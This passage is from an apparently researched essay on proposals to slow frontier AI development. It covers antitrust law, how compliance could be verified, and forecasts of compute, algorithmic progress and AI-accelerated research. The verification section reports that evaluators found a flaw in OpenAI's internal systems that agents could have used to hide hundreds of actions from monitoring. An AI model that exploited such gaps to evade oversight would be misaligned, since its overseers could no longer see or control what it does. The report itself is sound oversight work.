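But a leader benefits from a slowdown only if the companies behind it must slow down too. TechCentral.ie cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. If Anthropic and OpenAI halved their pace and the open developers did not, the gap would shrink by half a month every month and disappear after eight months. Some of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, which an American law would not directly restrain. Alberto assumes that China is too far behind for pacing to endanger the American lead, but a four-month gap gives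 little support for that assumption.

Open models processed more than half of the text at Vercel in August, up from 13% in April, although Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there. If the leading developers stopped improving their models, rivals would find it easier to win that spending. Amodei's proposal could therefore strengthen Anthropic against small American rivals while weakening it against Chinese ones.

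Some critics see the essay as marketing for the listing. Calling a product dangerous can advertise its power, and the timing was convenient. Yet Amodei had asked the Senate for testing and auditing of AI models in 2023, long before the listing. His motives matter less than the terms of any agreement. Exempting small developers working far below the frontier would answer much of the cartel objection, while a rule that imposed a high fixed cost on everyone would confirm it.

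### Antitrust law

A private agreement to slow down could be illegal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise between competitors to delay better products limits what customers can buy, much as a production quota would. In 1969 American carmakers settled a federal lawsuit over an alleged conspiracy to delay pollution controls.

Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that a profession could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar claim.

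The legal risk depends on what developers agree to do. Two developers that share information about a security flaw, or adopt the same test for dangerous capabilities, can each still choose their own speed. Agreeing on a limit on training compute or a joint release date removes that choice and carries much more risk. However, companies are generally allowed to lobby together for a law, and a law that imposed the limit would make a private agreement unnecessary. This gives Amodei another reason to prefer regulation, and it makes Trump's refusal a bigger obstacle than it would be if developers were free to make their own agreements.

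### Checking that everyone has slowed

Even a legal agreement would need a way to detect cheating. The same chips can train models or serve customers, so an outsider could tell little from a data centre's electricity use about which they were doing. A limit on the size of the final training run would also fail to cover much of the progress, as GPT-5 showed. Under Musk's version, in which developers only hold back releases, the public would have almost no evidence of whether they were complying.

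Evaluators inside the company could see much more, including training plans, experiments and internal models, but a pilot review of OpenAI earlier in 2026 shows how hard their work can be. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

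The evaluators' independence is also open to question. Anthropic pays Accenture, just as companies pay their auditors, so an evaluator that is too strict might lose the contract. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative objects that part of METR's funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These ties are a reason to have a government or a group of rival developers appoint the evaluators, though they are not evidence that METR's findings are wrong. OpenAI would probably trust a report on Anthropic more if it had helped choose the evaluators.

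The same access between countries would let a rival's inspectors see unreleased models and the methods behind them. While confirming that a laboratory had slowed down, they might also learn enough to help their own country catch up. Amodei acknowledges that this third step would be much harder than the other two.

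## How fast AI would advance if spending slowed

If developers agreed to slow down, or if investors stopped funding them, AI models would still improve, because chips keep getting cheaper and researchers keep finding better methods. The size of the slowdown would depend on how much of past progress came from increased spending, and on whether researchers could keep finding better methods at the same rate without more compute.

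### What has made training runs larger

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The cost of training them has grown about 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 1.49 times as much computing power each year as the year before. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, so these two trends are enough to explain the growth. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of it and cheaper computing for a quarter.

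Some of the extra spending paid for longer training runs, which occupy chips for more time. In a separate breakdown of growth in training compute since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that the length of training runs grew by a factor of 1.53 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Longer training therefore accounted for about a third of the growth.

Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer that starts early is committed to chips and methods that soon go out of date. Suppose the amount a month of training achieves grows at a continuous rate of g a year. A run that starts T years before its deadline achieves an amount proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. If chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, g is about 1.5 and the best length is eight months. If the monthly training budget also grows by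 a factor of 2.3 a year, the best length falls to five months.

Epoch AI thinks compute growth could slow after 2027 when training runs stop getting longer, unless developers make up for it by training on more chips at once. Without the contribution from longer runs, fivefold growth would fall to roughly 3.3-fold.

### How long the next tenfold increase would take

If compute grows by a factor of G each year, a tenfold increase takes ln 10 / ln G years. At fivefold annual growth, that is 1.4 years. If developers kept their training budgets flat and relied on cheaper chips alone, with compute per dollar growing 1.49 times a year, it would take 5.8 years. At 1.4 times a year, it would take 6.8 years.

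Algorithms also improve, which reduces the compute a model needs to reach a given capability. Researchers multiply this algorithmic efficiency by training compute to get "effective compute". If efficiency triples every year, as in the estimates Ord used, effective compute now grows 15-fold a year and takes 0.85 years to rise tenfold. With flat training budgets, it would still grow about 4.5-fold a year and take 1.5 years to rise tenfold, less than twice as long.

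A tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. This estimate follows from the relationship between compute and capability used in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released 15 months earlier.

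A freeze that began in late 2026 might not take full effect until about the end of 2028, because Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build.

### Better algorithms also need compute

The 1.5-year figure assumes that researchers would keep finding better algorithms at the same rate on a flat budget. But they find those algorithms by running experiments, which took up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If a developer's experiments stopped growing, its algorithms would probably improve more slowly.

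The last column of the table shows what happens if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, with both measured in logarithms.

| Growth in training compute | Years to tenfold compute | Years to tenfold effective compute, algorithms still improving 3× a year | The same, with algorithmic progress slowing in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current trend (5× a year) | 1.4 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
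| Spending doubles each year (3×) | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Flat spending (1.49×) | 5.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

With flat spending, the next tenfold step takes 1.5 years if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute growth and 3.4 years if it depends on it completely. The true figure is probably in between, since researchers can also make progress by thinking harder about the experiments they already run.

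The threefold rate is itself uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, partly because they measure different things. Applied to the flat-spending case, with no slowdown in algorithmic progress, these estimates give very different waits:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to tenfold effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5× | 2.9 |
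| Pre-training, frontier-sized models | 2.5× | 1.8 |
| Pre-training, an earlier estimate | 3× | 1.5 |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5× | 1.4 |
| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10× | 0.9 |

At the highest rate of algorithmic progress, a developer with a flat budget would advance about as fast as the first table shows for a developer with a growing budget. Researchers don't observe algorithmic progress directly, and usually infer it from the improvement that growth in compute does not explain. An error in estimating the compute of recent models therefore causes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress, and developers have published little about that compute since 2024.

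If a new method mainly helps large models, some of the apparent progress in algorithms depends on developers training larger and larger models. A developer that froze spending and stopped increasing the size of its training runs would then also miss part of that progress.

### A forecast of time horizons under slower scaling

METR introduced its time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), where it expected limits on compute to slow progress "somewhat" and extra investment in algorithms to make up part of the difference. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) predicted a much larger slowdown in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assuming that experimental compute is what limits algorithmic progress.

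Their model has two parts. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency A improves at a rate

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is experimental compute, λ describes how much more progress comes from additional experiments, and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Both time horizons and research compute had grown at steady exponential rates until 2025. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving one halves the other.

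They then applied this rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, four years later than if the trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown starts. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months until 2028 and every 14 months after that. A milestone two doublings beyond the 2028 level would arrive 14 months late, and one six doublings beyond it would arrive 42 months late.

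To check the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared large and small members of two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose training methods barely differed within each family. Horizons rose with compute roughly as the model requires, although the gains levelled off somewhat at the top. Allowing for this made the forecast delays longer. When they also counted human researchers as an input, halving compute growth slowed horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

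The main objection is that the model rules out AI-driven research from the start, because in it more research labour, human or artificial, cannot make up for missing experiments. The assumption of steady growth also looks weaker than it did in 2025. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Training compute had already been growing about fivefold a year since 2020, so a change of method seems to have more than doubled the pace of improvement.

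### Why Ord expects slower progress from 2027

Ord (2025) thinks the shift to reinforcement learning will bring only a temporary gain. In *How well does RL scale?*, he argues that it improves models surprisingly little for the compute it uses. He attributes most of the improvement to models learning to make good use of longer reasoning, which makes every answer more expensive, and only a small part to better answers of the same length.

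By February 2026, he had estimated in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Reinforcement learning would then no longer be cheap to expand, as Epoch AI had also argued about GPT-5's successors. He therefore expected some slowing in 2026, though not necessarily much, and "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

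Ord based this forecast on judgement, not a fitted model. He allowed that a new scaling method or AI systems that speed up research could prove him wrong. The ECI has risen steadily through 2026 with no sign of a slowdown yet, but 2027 has not begun. Ord also argued that benchmark scores had become less representative, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks with checkable answers, which are also the tasks developers train on most. Higher scores could therefore hide slower progress on other work.

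Naam makes a related objection to forecasts based on time horizons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI, he finds that models handle much shorter tasks at work than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had published less detail.

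### Revenue as a forecasting tool

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, uses revenue as one of three ways to estimate when AI could replace human programmers at an AI company. This milestone, which it calls an "Automated Coder", is reached when a leading developer would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, fit a curve relating the ECI to the leading developer's annualised revenue, which has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. They guess how much revenue such a company would have when it reached the milestone, and use the curve to find the corresponding ECI score. Because this method ties revenue to capability rather than directly to the date, they can account for a slowdown in data centre construction. If the milestone were 15 points away, reaching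 it would take about 1.1 years at the current pace of 14 points a year and 2.1 years at half that pace.

The revenue method gave dates close to those from the other two methods, which extrapolate time horizons and the speed-up AI gives programmers. The AI Futures Project found this agreement encouraging. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They also gave the programming speed-up more weight than revenue.

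Revenue can change for many reasons unrelated to capability. The forecasters acknowledge that it depends on profit margins and on how much compute a developer uses to serve customers. They assumed revenue growth would slow from Anthropic's tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold.

Estimating AI progress from revenue could be badly misleading, as Anthropic's third quarter shows. Its revenue grew by about 45% on the previous quarter, or roughly 4.4-fold at a yearly rate. On the fitted curve, that corresponds to an ECI gain of under 10 points a year, when the frontier was gaining 14. Price cuts and customers' spending limits explain part of the revenue slowdown, and a compute shortage can also hold down revenue while models keep improving. Revenue is more useful for forecasting whether developers can afford the next increase in compute than for measuring what their current models can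 do.

### Whether supply runs short before money does

Growth in training compute could slow even if developers could pay for more. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, while the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year. The share of new computing power used by the largest runs has therefore roughly doubled each year. At that rate, if the largest run used 2% of one year's new supply, the largest run five years later would need 64% of that year's supply, leaving little for customers or experiments. Once the share stops rising, training compute can grow only as fast as supply, and a tenfold increase takes 2.5 years instead of 1.4.

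Power, memory chips and grid connections limit supply in different ways:

- **Power.** On the same chips, ten times the compute needs about ten times the electricity. The largest data centres already use close to a gigawatt each. OpenAI's planned expansion to about 30 gigawatts by 2030 would raise its power needs about 1.7-fold a year.
- **Grid connections.** A finished data centre is useless until it has electricity, and a utility may need years to build new lines and substations. Developers can pay for generators on site, but they still need permits and fuel.
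- **Memory chips.** AI processors need fast memory mounted beside them, and three companies make nearly all of it. New memory factories take years to build, so in the short run extra orders mostly raise prices.

Local opposition adds to these delays. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from The Economist showing that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, about 11% of the cloud companies' expected capex for 2026 alone, so cancellations have not yet come close to stopping the expansion.

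Supply can also respond quickly where factories and sites are ready. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom doubled its shipments of Google's AI chips between the second and third quarters of 2026. It also finds that the capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so developers can serve many more customers without a proportional increase in chips. Epoch AI expects the main trends in training compute, cost and data centre size to continue through 2030.

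In 2026, Anthropic was limited by the supply of compute rather than by money, while OpenAI is closer to being limited by money. Over several years the two limits are hard to separate, because suppliers build factories and power plants only if they expect developers to keep buying.

When chip supply limits AI more than spending does, a fall in spending may slow progress less than expected. Suppose factories can make only $100 billion worth of chips at normal prices, but developers spend $130 billion and bid prices up by 30%. If developers cut their budgets to $100 billion, prices return to normal and they get the same number of chips. Further cuts would reduce the number of chips, and even the first cut might lead chipmakers to cancel a factory that would have opened three years later.

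### Could AI-driven research replace more spending?

An AI developer with a flat budget might still speed up if its models did enough of the research. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong that effect would have to be to produce what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems keep speeding up progress without more researchers, training compute or other outside inputs.

In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

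(return to research) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better algorithms) > 1.

They estimate the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last at 6.5, the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to make research about 15% more productive.

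Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each ECI point has raised productivity by about 9% in recent years. Anthropic staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, whereas early 2025 models had no clear effect. A fourfold gain spread over 16 ECI points works out to about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated the gain, but they also think each new point has been adding more than the last.

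At 9%, AI would partly offset the effect of a spending freeze. The model allows for a case in which doubling research effort doubles the speed at which researchers improve algorithms. In that case, with no growth in outside inputs, the yearly percentage gain in efficiency would fall to a little over a third of its starting rate by the time efficiency had risen tenfold, compared with a tenth without AI's help. At the 15% threshold, the yearly gain wouldn't fall at all.

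Several bottlenecks could keep the effect from growing. Suppose a training run costs $100 million, split equally between two processes, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total falls to $55 million. Even if that process became free, the total would still be $50 million unless AI also made the other one cheaper. Research could stall in the same way if AI makes coding nearly free but testing ideas still requires scarce chips. AI might also get much better at tasks with checkable scores, including parts of AI research, without becoming equally useful to most businesses.

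Two months later, on 5 November, METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR guessed AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If both estimates are right, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and AI multiplied that pace by about 1.7.

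All the AI Futures forecasters now expect an AI that could replace a developer's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers choose to slow down substantially. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi considers this possible but puts the chance below 50%. Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence was proprietary and could help competitors.

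Even if METR is right, its estimate does not show that Anthropic could keep up this pace on a flat budget. The company's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year at the time, so its AI researchers had more and more chips for their experiments. Running these AI researchers also takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If its total compute stopped growing, OpenAI could run more AI researchers only by taking chips from customers, training or the researchers' experiments.
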